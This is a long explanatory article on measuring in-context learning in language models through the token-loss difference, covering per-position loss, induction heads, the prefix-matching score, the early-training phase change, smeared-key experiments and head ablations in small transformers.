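# Measuring the emergence of in-context learning from training loss curves

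## Training loss, context and in-context learning

A language model is a program that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Such models predict the later parts of a text better than the earlier parts, because the preceding text supplies names, a subject, a style and sometimes a pattern to continue. Researchers call this use of the preceding text in-context learning. This learning does not change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so whatever the model gains from one text does not carry over to the next.

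A model with random weights cannot learn from its context, so a fully trained model that can must have acquired the ability during training. The loss curve, which records the model's prediction errors as training proceeds, may show when this happens. The usual evidence is the token-loss difference, which compares errors early and late in a text and jumps within a short window near the start of training. What the model has begun to do at that point depends on which tokens account for the improvement and on how "in-context learning" is defined.

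### Tokens and loss

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A common word is usually one token, but an unusual name is split into several. For example, "The Dursleys" is four tokens in the models studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022).

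At each position the model gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training compares this forecast with the token that really comes next. The cross-entropy loss at position t is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

L(t) = −ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, 1 nat when the probability is 0.37, and 4.6 nats when it is 0.01. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats at every position, which is roughly where an untrained model starts.

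Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.02 to the correct tokens in a four-token text. The losses are 0.69, 0.11, 2.30 and 3.91, with a mean of 1.75 nats. More than half of the total comes from the last token. If the probability of that token rises to 0.9 and the other three stay the same, the mean drops to 0.80. A surname affects the average in a similar way when it is nearly impossible to guess at its first appearance and nearly certain at its second.

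### The training curve and its checkpoints

In each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of texts, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Kaplan and colleagues typically trained for 250,000 steps, each on a batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about half a million tokens. The training loss curve plots the average loss against the number of steps. It falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly, and Kaplan and colleagues could fit the part after an initial transient with a simple power law.

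The loss curve is smooth partly because it averages over many tokens. Wang (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the losses of individual tokens, each in its own context, across more than a hundred training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. The improvement on a given token was concentrated in a short stretch of training, and the distribution of these stretches over the run accounted for the shape of the smooth overall curve. A curve without a kink can therefore contain many sudden gains. A kink is visible only when a change affects many tokens at about the same time, and Olsson and colleagues remark that the arrival of an ability such as arithmetic would be microscopic on the curve.

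Researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model from single points in training, and test them afterwards to find out what the model could do at each point. Olsson and colleagues kept 200 checkpoints of each small model, one every 50 steps, but only 14 or 15 of each large one, mostly at step numbers that doubled each time. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, saved one every 100 steps. The spacing limits how precisely researchers can date an ability. If an ability is absent at step 2,048 and present at step 4,096, with no checkpoint in between, they can't tell when in that interval it appeared.

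### Loss by position

The ordinary loss curve also averages over positions in the text, which hides how loss changes with the amount of context. To measure this, one runs a checkpoint on many texts and computes the mean loss separately for the first token, the second, and so on. A single text isn't enough because some tokens are harder to predict than others, and the 500th token may be a comma in one text and a surname in another.

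Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss at each position in a 1,024-token context and found that it falls approximately as a power law in position. Each doubling of the position multiplies the loss by about the same factor, so most of the improvement comes early in the context and the rest is spread over hundreds of tokens. They also tracked individual positions during training and found that the model learned short-range information first and longer-range correlations later. This suggests that different uses of context begin at different points in training.

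Some of the fall in loss with position comes from language itself and would appear with any good predictor. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses conditional entropy, the loss that a perfect predictor would still incur after seeing the previous n tokens. This loss cannot rise as n grows, because a perfect predictor can always ignore the extra tokens. The paper adds the hypothesis that it decays as a power law in n. The argument depends on the statistics of the text being the same at every position, which is only roughly true because documents have beginnings and ends.

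Real models fall short of the perfect predictor by different amounts at different positions. Kaplan and colleagues found that even modest models trained on contexts of just eight tokens could beat the largest full-context models on the very earliest tokens, presumably because they could use all their capacity on those tokens. How loss varies with position also depends on the kind of data. According to *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), loss follows a power law plus a constant across the positions of a text or the frames of a video. In images, which the models generate pixel by pixel, loss is highest at the first pixels and near the centre. A gap between early and late loss therefore depends on both the model's ability and how predictable the data are at each position.

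### Two meanings of in-context learning

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) gave "in-context learning" its better-known sense. GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, received a prompt containing a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new case to complete. Brown and colleagues called this setting few-shot and typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048-token context. One-shot prompts contain a single example, and zero-shot prompts contain only an instruction. The model's weights do not change in any of these settings. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

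In this sense, in-context learning is measured by accuracy on a chosen set of tasks. On the trivia questions of the TriviaQA benchmark, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Since the model achieved most of its final score without examples, a rise in few-shot accuracy during training may mean that it has become better at using examples or that it has learned more facts.

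The other sense, which goes back to measurements by Kaplan and colleagues, defines in-context learning as the fall in loss at later positions. It is measured on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues adopted it because it is more general and does not depend on a choice of tasks, though they conceded that it does not isolate specific behaviours of interest. They called few-shot learning the micro perspective and loss by position the macro one, and took the two to correlate on average.

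A model could improve at using context to predict text without improving at learning tasks from examples, or the reverse. A long report that repeats the same company name forty times becomes easier to predict as it goes on, even though it contains no task to learn. A model might also become able to infer a translation task from three examples while its average loss on web pages barely changes, since few web pages contain lists of that sort. Whether the two abilities emerge together in training is an empirical question, and answering it requires more than one number measured on ordinary text.

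### The induction circuit

Models predict repeated names with low loss because of a mechanism that researchers have analyzed in some detail. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network with a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a vector, a long list of numbers that at first encodes only the token at that position and, in some designs, its place in the text. Each layer adds information to the vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes attention heads as the components that move information between positions. A head computes a query for the current position and a key for that position and every earlier one. The better a position's key fits the query, the larger its share of the head's attention, and the shares add up to 1. The head then moves information from the positions it attends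 to into the current one.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Take this sentence:

*The Dursleys had a secret, and the neighbours never asked the Dursleys about it.*

Suppose that the name splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", and that the model has just reached the second "urs".

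1. **The previous-token head.** In an earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and records which token stands there. The first "leys" thus carries a note in its vector: the token before this one was "urs".
2. **The match.** In a later layer, the induction head at the second "urs" forms a query for positions whose note reads "urs". The key at the first "leys" fits, so most of the attention goes there.
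3. **The copy.** The head transfers the identity of the attended token to the current position and raises the probability of "leys" as the next token.

The result is inductive copying, which means predicting that whatever followed a token earlier will follow it again. This needs no knowledge of the Dursleys and works equally well on nonsense. It can also favour the wrong word. At the "the" after "asked", it finds the earlier "the" and incorrectly makes "neighbours" more likely.

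The circuit needs two layers because a head in an earlier layer must first write the note recording which token came before. A head computes its attention from the vectors at two positions, the current one and the one being compared with it. In the first layer, the vector at "leys" contains no information about the "urs" before it, so no head there can select "leys" on that basis. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot use each other's results. Olsson and colleagues accordingly found no induction heads in ordinary one-layer models. Heads in these models can still raise the probability of tokens that have appeared before, but they cannot take into account what came just before those tokens.

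The three steps describe a minimal version of the mechanism. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, tested it in two-layer models and published the results in a comment alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He replaced the real attention patterns with idealised ones and compared the loss with that of a model lacking the head. Attending only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a simple exact-match rule recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10%, which left about a quarter of its contribution unexplained even in these small models.

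### The prefix-matching score

To find induction heads in a large model, researchers use a test on random tokens, where repetition is the only thing that helps prediction. They draw s tokens at random and repeat them, leaving off the last one: r₁ r₂ … rₛ r₁ r₂ … rₛ₋₁. For head h in layer l, Şahin and colleagues give the prefix-matching score as

PrefixMatching(l, h) = 1/(s − 1) × the sum, for i from 1 to s − 1, of A(s + i, i + 1)

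where A(a, b) is the share of attention that the head at position a gives to position b. At position s + i the current token is rᵢ. The same token stood at position i, and the token after it stands at i + 1, which is where an induction head should attend. With s = 4 the score is the mean of A(5, 2), A(6, 3) and A(7, 4). If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The prefix-matching score does not measure copying. In their larger models, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well but lowered the probability of the token they attended to. A high score is also weak evidence of what a head does on real text. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on a separate copying score, and it helped with translation on passages in several languages. The essay *Some common confusion about induction heads*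 notes that "induction head" has two definitions, a mechanism worked out in two-layer models and a behaviour on random tokens, and that evidence for the behaviour in a large model does not establish the mechanism. A head with a richer function may default to induction on random tokens because nothing else is useful there.

### Extractive and abstractive tasks

If copying explains much of the gain from context, it makes sense to divide few-shot tasks by whether copying can solve them. In an extractive task, the model has to pick the answer out of the prompt. Şahin and colleagues give the example "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", where the rule is to take the first word and the answer is "pen". In an abstractive task, the model has to produce an answer that is not in the prompt, as in "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", where the answer is "Cairo". Şahin and colleagues take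 the distinction from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023), which also identified function-vector heads, attention heads whose output contains a representation of the task shown in the examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats these heads as distinct from induction heads, though correlated with them.

The division has some basis inside the models. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) reports that removing feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position on its own, reduced accuracy on an abstractive task. Accuracy on an extractive task held up well even with a large proportion of those layers removed. The paper counts a task as extractive only if the exact answer tokens occur in the context, so turning "silver" into "Silver" is abstractive.

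Tasks with few possible answers are harder to categorize. If the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, the examples in the prompt will usually include the correct label, so a model can get some answers right by repeating a label from the examples without using the review's content.

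## The score that compares early and late tokens

The token-loss difference condenses the curve of loss against position into one number per checkpoint:

token-loss difference = L̄(50) − L̄(500)

Here L̄(t) is the loss at position t, averaged over many texts. A score of 0 means that the model predicts the 500th token no better than the 50th. Because L̄ averages negative log probabilities, a score of 0.4 nats means that the geometric mean of the correct token's probability is e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

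Suppose a checkpoint has losses of 5.1, 0.2 and 3.4 nats at the 50th token of three texts, and 0.3, 4.0 and 3.2 nats at the 500th. The means are 2.9 and 2.5, so the difference is 0.4, even though the later token was much harder to predict than the earlier one in the second text.

### Computation, positions and sign

Olsson and colleagues drew 10,000 texts of 512 tokens at random from their dataset, ran every checkpoint on all of them and saved the loss of each token. For each checkpoint, they then averaged the losses at each position across the texts, which gave 512 means. The score uses two of these means, so it depends on 20,000 tokens, two from each text.

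A sample of that size leaves some noise in the score. If the gap between the two losses in a single text has a standard deviation of 4 nats, the mean over 10,000 texts has a standard error of 4/√10,000, or 0.04 nats, which would be a tenth of a typical score. But Olsson and colleagues used the same texts for every checkpoint and model, so an unusually hard surname at position 500 raises the loss for all of them. Much of the error therefore cancels when two checkpoints are compared, so changes in the score are more reliable than its absolute level.

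They chose the two positions "somewhat arbitrarily" but gave reasons. By the 50th token, a text has usually established its language and document type, so recognizing that it is Python code rather than a novel adds little to the score. The 500th token is near the end of the test texts, which were 512 tokens long. The models could take in 8,192 tokens, so the limit came from the texts.

A 2022 paper defined the "in-context learning score" as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, though one passage reverses the order. Under that definition, a model that gains from context has a negative score, and an improvement appears on a plot as a step down. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt subtracted the later loss from the earlier one so that higher is better. They proposed the name "token-loss difference" because most of the literature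 uses "in-context learning" for few-shot learning. Their texts were 10,000 examples from the Pile, a public collection of varied text.

### What the difference measures

A model's mean loss at position t is the sum of two parts. The conditional entropy H(t) is the loss that a perfect predictor would have. The excess loss X(t) is the average of ln(p/q), where p is the token's true probability and q is the probability the model gave it. X(t) is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

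L̄(t) = H(t) + X(t)

*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) treats the measured loss of language models as a proxy for H(t), to study how prediction improves with longer contexts. Strictly, the loss of any real model is an upper bound, as *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) notes in estimating the entropy of English. Subtracting the two positions gives

token-loss difference = [H(50) − H(500)] + [X(50) − X(500)]

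The entropy bracket has a simple meaning if the text is stationary. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, define a stationary source as one in which the probability of a block of symbols does not depend on where the block stands. Predicting token 50 from the 49 tokens before it is then exactly as hard as predicting token 500 from tokens 451 to 499 alone:

H(50) = H(token 500 | tokens 451 to 499)

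H(500) = H(token 500 | tokens 1 to 499)

The two lines differ only in whether the predictor also has tokens 1 to 450. Their difference is a conditional mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about token 500 that comes from adding the distant tokens to the nearby ones. Call it I. For a stationary source,

token-loss difference = I + X(50) − X(500)

For a source with I = 0.5 nats, a model might have an excess loss of 0.3 nats at position 50. If it uses only the previous 49 tokens, its excess loss at position 500 is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the score is 0. If it learns to use most of the distant information and its excess loss at position 500 drops to 0.4, the score rises to 0.4. A perfect predictor would score 0.5, which is lower than the 0.8 scored by a model that was perfect at position 500 but still had an excess loss of 0.3 at position 50.

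The test texts stay the same during training, so both entropies in the formula are constant, and any change in the score between checkpoints equals the change in X(50) − X(500). A rising score means that the excess loss has fallen more at position 500 than at position 50, or has risen less. This holds whether or not the text is stationary.

In information theory, Crutchfield and Feldman call the drop in conditional entropy from one additional symbol the predictability gain, and I is the sum of these gains from position 51 to position 500. They also define the excess entropy, which is the sum, over all positions, of the conditional entropy minus its limit. Excess entropy covers all the structure in a source, including spelling and grammar that a predictor can pick up within a few tokens. The token-loss difference leaves out whatever the nearest 49 tokens already supply and anything that only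 helps after token 500.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, give a precise sense in which the drop is learning. They define a learning curve as the number of extra bits an observer needs to encode the next observation, compared with an observer who has watched forever. One example is a chain of magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. If the coupling between neighbouring spins has a known, fixed strength, only the last spin helps to predict the next, so the observer learns nothing from a longer record. If the strength changes from one long stretch to another, the observer can estimate its current value, and the estimate improves with every spin. For a source with K unknown parameters, their result implies that the learning curve falls as K/(2N) nats after N observations, once N is large. Ten unknown parameters would then contribute 5 × (1/49 − 1/499),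 or about 0.09 nats, to the token-loss difference of an ideal observer. The total can't be used to tell what the observer inferred, because an author's habits of style and a recurring surname could each contribute the same amount.

A score of 0.4 can't be read as a measurement of I, because nobody knows the excess losses. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) correctly treats a model's mean loss as an upper bound on the conditional entropy at each context length, but the difference between two upper bounds doesn't bound the difference between the entropies. The paper's measurements do give some idea of how well models approximate the text. Four models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, gave considerably different results on contexts shorter than 100 characters, but three of them gave almost identical results beyond 1,000. At the 4.8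 characters per token of one of these models, positions 50 and 500 correspond to about 240 and 2,400 characters. For three of the models, the average loss at long contexts also matched the average uncertainty of the model's own predictions. A near-perfect predictor would show this match, but so would a very poor one that ignored context and gave each token its overall frequency in the language.

### Texts have beginnings

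Real documents are only roughly stationary, since they open with headlines, introductions and definitions that later sentences rely on. If position 1 of the test text is the start of a document, position 50 is always near the opening and position 500 is always further in. Tokens at one position may then be harder or easier to predict than tokens at the other for reasons unrelated to the amount of context.

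To allow for this, let N(t) be the entropy of token t given only the 49 tokens before it. In a stationary text N(t) is the same everywhere. In general,

H(50) − H(500) = I − [N(500) − N(50)]

If text becomes harder to predict from nearby tokens as a document goes on, the bracket is positive and the score understates what the distant tokens contribute. With I = 0.6 and a drift of 0.2, a perfect predictor would score only 0.4.

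*Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (Verma, Tomlin and Klein, 2023) found drift in this direction using a trigram model, which predicts each word by counting what has followed the previous two words. On a stationary text, even a crude predictor with a fixed window has the same average loss at every position. But the trigram model's loss tended to rise over the course of documents in three collections of English news text and one of Arabic.

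Verma and colleagues were testing Genzel and Charniak's 2002 hypothesis that writers keep the amount of new information per word constant. On this view, words become harder to predict from their neighbours as a document goes on, and the growing context offsets this. If the hypothesis were exactly true, a perfect predictor would have a token-loss difference of zero, however much it used the distant context. Verma and colleagues found no clear support for this. With versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on each collection, the loss fell sharply at the start of documents. After that, it rose and levelled off in web news articles, declined slowly in the *New York Times*, and rose slowly before falling in the Arabic newspaper. A score that compares two fixed positions will therefore vary with the kind of document.

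How the texts are prepared can also affect the score. Verma and colleagues traced the early rise in the web articles to the title they placed before each article's text. The title made the first words much easier to predict but gave only a marginal advantage after 100 words. Position 50 falls within those 100 words and position 500 is well past them, so including titles should lower the token-loss difference even if the model doesn't change.

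Genre also matters: Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on web text and Wikipedia was still falling slowly after thousands of characters, while the loss on poems seemed to level off. Models with different vocabularies reach their 500th token after different amounts of text, so Scheibner and colleagues converted everything to characters. The models in the 2022 work all had vocabularies of the same size and were tested on the same texts, which makes their scores easier to compare with one another than with scores from elsewhere.

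Cutting each test text from a random place in a long document reduces the drift by making all positions statistically similar, but the opening tokens may then refer to things outside the excerpt. Scheibner and colleagues deleted a random number of characters from the start of each text, but at most 100, or about 20 tokens, so position 50 is still near the opening. If every checkpoint is tested on the same texts, though, drift affects only the level of the score and cannot make it change during training.

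### What the subtraction hides

A model with losses of 4.0 nats at position 50 and 3.6 at position 500 has the same token-loss difference, 0.4 nats, as a model with losses of 2.4 and 2.0. The weaker model typically gives the right token a probability of 0.018 at position 50 and 0.027 at position 500, while the stronger model gives it 0.091 and 0.135. The probability rises by the same factor in both models, but the stronger model predicts far better at both positions. Its gain from context is also a larger share of its earlier loss, at 17% compared with 10%.

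The two gains may also differ in difficulty. Olsson and colleagues point out that early in training a model can lower its loss a lot by simple means, such as memorising which words tend to follow which, while later improvements are smaller and require more sophisticated methods. Because the loss at position 50 keeps falling during training, a score that stays at 0.4 may come to represent increasingly hard predictions, possibly made by new mechanisms. A flat score is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped getting better at using context.

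The score can also rise because a model has become worse. If early loss rises from 2.4 to 2.9 and late loss from 2.0 to 2.3, the score increases from 0.4 to 0.6 even though predictions are worse at both positions. Olsson and colleagues saw a similar effect when they disabled attention heads one at a time in small attention-only models. For most heads that were not induction heads, disabling the head increased the measured gain from context. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or from the preceding text. Damaging the general knowledge leaves more room for the preceding text to improve predictions, which widens the gap between early and late loss.

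The token-loss difference can fall when a model improves. Verma and colleagues found that further training on news articles lowered GPT-2's loss on news, most of all at the beginnings of documents. They suggest that the original model had to infer the type of text from the context, while the retrained model was already adapted to news. To the extent that this early advantage lasts to the 50th token, the retrained model would have a lower token-loss difference even though its predictions are better. Reporting the loss at both positions alongside the score would make all these cases easy to distinguish.

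### The same score at every size

Olsson and colleagues measured a token-loss difference of roughly 0.4 nats in models with two or more layers, from tiny two-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The score jumped early in training and changed little afterward. One-layer models never gained much from the later context. Olsson and colleagues had expected larger models to score higher, as they do on most measures, and listed the similarity across sizes among their unexplained curiosities.

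Part of the answer is that although large models predict better than small ones throughout the text, they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, loss falls by about the same amount in models of all sizes. Kaplan and colleagues found a related pattern in 2020, in which larger models improved faster over the early tokens of a text. A large model may need less context because it has learned more about the world, so it can identify a subject from a few words when a small model needs a paragraph. This advantage is in place by position 50, so it lowers the loss at positions 50 and 500 by about the same amount.

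*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* uses a power law plus a constant, which can be written as c + A·t^(−α). The constant c cancels in the token-loss difference, leaving A·(50^(−α) − 500^(−α)). Two models whose curves differ only in c beyond the first few dozen tokens therefore have the same score.

The score stays nearly constant because a thousandfold increase in parameters lowers the excess losses X(50) and X(500) by nearly equal amounts, but this does not fully explain the constancy. Larger models are more capable, but their loss is already lower and so harder to improve on. Olsson and colleagues found it mysterious that these two effects balance so closely. They suggest that what a model can learn from the distant context may overlap little with what it can learn in other ways, in which case the information from context would not become harder to extract as the model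 improves, but they did not test this. Since the score is about the same for a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, it cannot capture every difference in what they can do with a prompt.

The token-loss difference can stay constant over training even if the loss falls by a larger proportion at late positions than at early ones. If the losses at positions 50 and 500 go from 2.4 and 2.0 to 2.3 and 1.9, the difference stays at 0.4, but the loss falls by about 4% at position 50 and 5% at position 500. A later result from Scheibner and colleagues therefore need not conflict with the constant difference. They followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model through training and found that its loss at short contexts quickly came close to its final value, while its loss at long contexts improved more slowly. The effect was small, and their plot shows it as a greater logarithmic decrease, meaning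 a greater proportional one.

### Other positions and the slope

The two positions were a somewhat arbitrary choice, so the constant score could have been a coincidence. To check, Olsson and colleagues recomputed it for their larger models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, by comparing the final token of the context, number 8,192, with various earlier ones. The gain depended on the starting position, but for any given position it varied only slightly between models. For some starting positions, the small models gained slightly more than the large ones. Around token 100, their loss was falling a little faster, which Olsson and colleagues interpret as small models making easy gains that large models had already made.

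The result depends on leaving out the beginning of the text. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models did steadily better on every token except the first, which has no context. The gain would therefore be greater for large models if it were measured from the first token. *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) fits the loss by position with a curve that has one parameter for the gap between the first and last tokens and another for the level the loss approaches late in the text. The token-loss difference covers only the part of this gap that remains after 49 tokens.

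Olsson and colleagues also looked at the slope of the loss at every position, plotted against the logarithm of position. Going from token 50 to token 500 multiplies the position by ten, so the difference in loss between them is the gain per tenfold increase in context over that range. A score of 0.4 nats averages 0.12 nats for each doubling. The slope at each position shows whether the gain is spread over the range or is peculiar to the two endpoints. Very early in training, the loss largely stopped improving at around token 50. In later checkpoints it kept falling well beyond that point, so the score reflects a change in a long stretch of the curve.

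Neither check can show which tokens account for the gain, because the loss at each position is an average over easy and hard tokens. Scheibner and colleagues examined the distribution behind such averages and found that, as the context grew, a rising share of next tokens became almost perfectly predictable, while uncertainty about the others declined slowly. The two effects contributed about equally to the fall in average uncertainty.

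## The sudden jump early in training and how it was read in 2022

The 2022 work on the token-loss difference began with a small bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, discovered the bump, investigated which token losses changed most across it, and connected it to in-context learning. Catherine Olsson then led the collection of data from 34 models, and in March 2022 Olsson and colleagues published six arguments for the hypothesis that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large language models. They used "in-context learning" to mean the fall in loss at later token positions, although one of the arguments also drew on few-shot tasks.

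### The 34 models

Two series of small models had one to six layers, with 12 attention heads per layer. One series had no feed-forward layers, which makes its computations simple enough to analyze mathematically. A series of larger, ordinary transformers ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. A few more small models used a modified attention mechanism that makes it easier for induction heads to form.

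The small models trained on about 10 billion tokens of web pages, books and other text, including roughly a tenth Python code. No model saw the same text twice. Each model had only one training run, and all models trained on a given dataset saw the same texts in the same order. A peculiarity in that order would affect all of them at the same point, so their agreement is weaker evidence. As a partial check, Olsson and colleagues trained another set of small models on books alone, and the same changes appeared.

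At each checkpoint, the researchers recorded the model's losses on the test texts and measured every attention head's prefix-matching score on sequences of 25 random tokens repeated four times. This let them compare how the losses and the heads' scores changed during training.

### The phase change

Early in training, the token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. In probability terms, the typical advantage of the 500th token over the 50th grew from a factor of less than 1.16 to about 1.5. Olsson and colleagues estimated that more than 75% of the final difference formed in this window, which for large models comes perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. For the small models, they put the change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

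They called the window the phase change, by analogy with melting ice, because several other measurements also shifted during it. Induction heads appeared, as the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly from low values. These heads were in the last layer of the small attention-only models, while in the two largest models most of them were in the first half of the layers.

The loss curve also had a bump, where the loss fell more steeply than just before or just after. Loss curves are typically convex, meaning they get steadily flatter, and the bump was the only part of training where this curve was not convex.

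Olsson and colleagues picked one random token from each of the 10,000 test texts and recorded every checkpoint's losses on those tokens. Each checkpoint is then a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, and a training run is a path through that space. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the points vary most, and the first two give a two-dimensional map of the path. On this map, the models' paths turned sharply during the phase change. A turn means that the model has started improving on a different mix of tokens, which an average loss cannot show.

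One-layer models, which form no induction heads, showed none of these changes. Among the small models, the loss curves of deeper models seemed to first separate from the one-layer curve at the phase change. Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that one-layer transformers don't follow the same scaling laws as deeper ones, and Olsson and colleagues thought the lack of induction heads was a plausible reason.

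These coincidences are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the token-loss difference, the bump and the turn in the path all come from the same losses. If a model suddenly improves on many tokens late in the text, all three will probably change together. Olsson and colleagues also used the rate of change of the token-loss difference to choose the window they highlighted in their plots. The coincidence between the losses and the attention heads is more informative, because the prefix-matching score uses random tokens and measures attention, not loss.

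A change in the training settings could in principle have caused everything at once. In the small models, the researchers reduced weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, at about 5 billion tokens, after the phase change. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. That increase overlaps with the start of the small models' phase change, but it can't explain why one-layer models trained the same way had none.

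### Token losses in a passage from Harry Potter

To see what the models had learned, Olsson and colleagues compared losses at the start and end of the phase change on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Most of the changes were at tokens that occur several times in the passage. After the phase change, the model was better at predicting repeated sequences of tokens, but worse at predicting what followed a familiar token when the continuation was new.

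"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" plotted the loss on two tokens over the whole of training. One was "leys", at a point where "The Dursleys" had already appeared in the passage. Its loss fell sharply during the phase change, as expected from inductive copying.

The other token was "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", and its loss rose. "Mrs" had appeared twice before, both times followed by "Dursley", so an induction head at the third "Mrs" raises the probability of "D", the first token of "Dursley", and leaves less for "Potter". A person following the story would have some reason to expect "Potter", because the previous sentence ends with "the Potters". The loss rose despite this clue because copying depends on the preceding token, not on what the passage is about.

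This kind of copying is enough to raise the token-loss difference. Suppose it lowers the loss by 2 nats on one in eight tokens at position 500 and changes nothing at position 50, where there is less text to copy from. The difference then rises by 0.25 nats, about the size of the observed jump. In real text, some tokens at position 50 also repeat earlier ones, and some predictions get worse, so the improvement on repeated tokens at position 500 would have to be larger or more common to produce the same jump.

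Olsson and colleagues described the passage as a single anecdote meant to give an intuition. They also wrote that these were exactly the changes one would expect if induction heads contributed most of in-context learning. But one would also expect these changes if the jump reflects the model learning to copy and little else. The passage has names and phrases for the model to repeat, but no task to infer from examples. The 2022 paper thus already contained the evidence that copying drove the jump, but how much else the jump represented remained open.

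### Smeared keys

Induction heads and the jump may appear together because they have a common cause. For instance, a model might learn during the phase change to combine the work of heads in different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form and checked whether the jump moved.

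In an ordinary transformer, an induction head depends on an earlier head that records which token came before each position. The modified architecture, which they called "smeared keys", supplies this information directly. For each head, the key at position j becomes a mixture of the usual key and the key at the position before:

new k(j) = σ(α) · k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) · k(j − 1)

The model learns a separate α for each head, and σ converts it into a weight between 0 and 1. The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays the same. If σ(α) is close to 1, the head works in the ordinary way. If it is 0.1, the key at "leys" consists mostly of the key for "urs". A head at the second "urs" can then find the first "leys" by matching "urs", and copy it, without using an earlier layer.

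If induction heads are the main cause of the jump, one-layer models with smeared keys should show it, and deeper models might show it earlier than usual. If they are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the first prediction. One-layer models with smeared keys showed the jump, and two-layer models with smeared keys showed it earlier than ordinary models trained the same way. Olsson and colleagues wrote that the jump also came earlier in larger models, but they presented only one- and two-layer models with smeared keys.

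Later theoretical work supports the premise that ordinary one-layer models are at a disadvantage. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can do the task. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reports that two layers are also enough for a version of the task that matches any fixed number of preceding tokens. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) proves that one layer with a single head can represent an induction head if it uses a design similar to smeared keys.

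The experiment is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed one thing and the jump moved. However, it isn't a perfectly clean test of induction heads, because smeared keys let any head select positions by the preceding token, whatever the head then does with the information there. Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in the token-loss difference. Larger models might have further mechanisms, and the mechanism might change later in training.

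### Disabling heads in small models

Removing a head and measuring the losses again is the most direct way to find out what the head contributes. Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times, disabling one head at a time in small models at checkpoints throughout training. They considered these ablations by far their strongest evidence for the models tested.

Each ablation in the main results took two runs. In the first, the researchers ran the model normally on the texts and saved where every head attended. In the second, they replaced one head's output with zeros and forced all the other heads to attend to the same places as before. This separates what a head adds to the prediction from its influence on where later heads attend. For example, a previous-token head helps an induction head find the right position to copy from. The second run preserves that position, so the ablation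 does not measure this help, and the effect of copying is attributed to the induction head.

From the start of the phase change to the end of training, almost all of the token-loss difference in the small attention-only models appeared to come from induction heads. This result is easy to interpret because, apart from a rescaling, the models' output is a sum of one term for each head and one that depends only on the current token. The current token alone cannot produce a gain from context, so the whole gain must come from the heads, and removing a head approximately subtracts its share.

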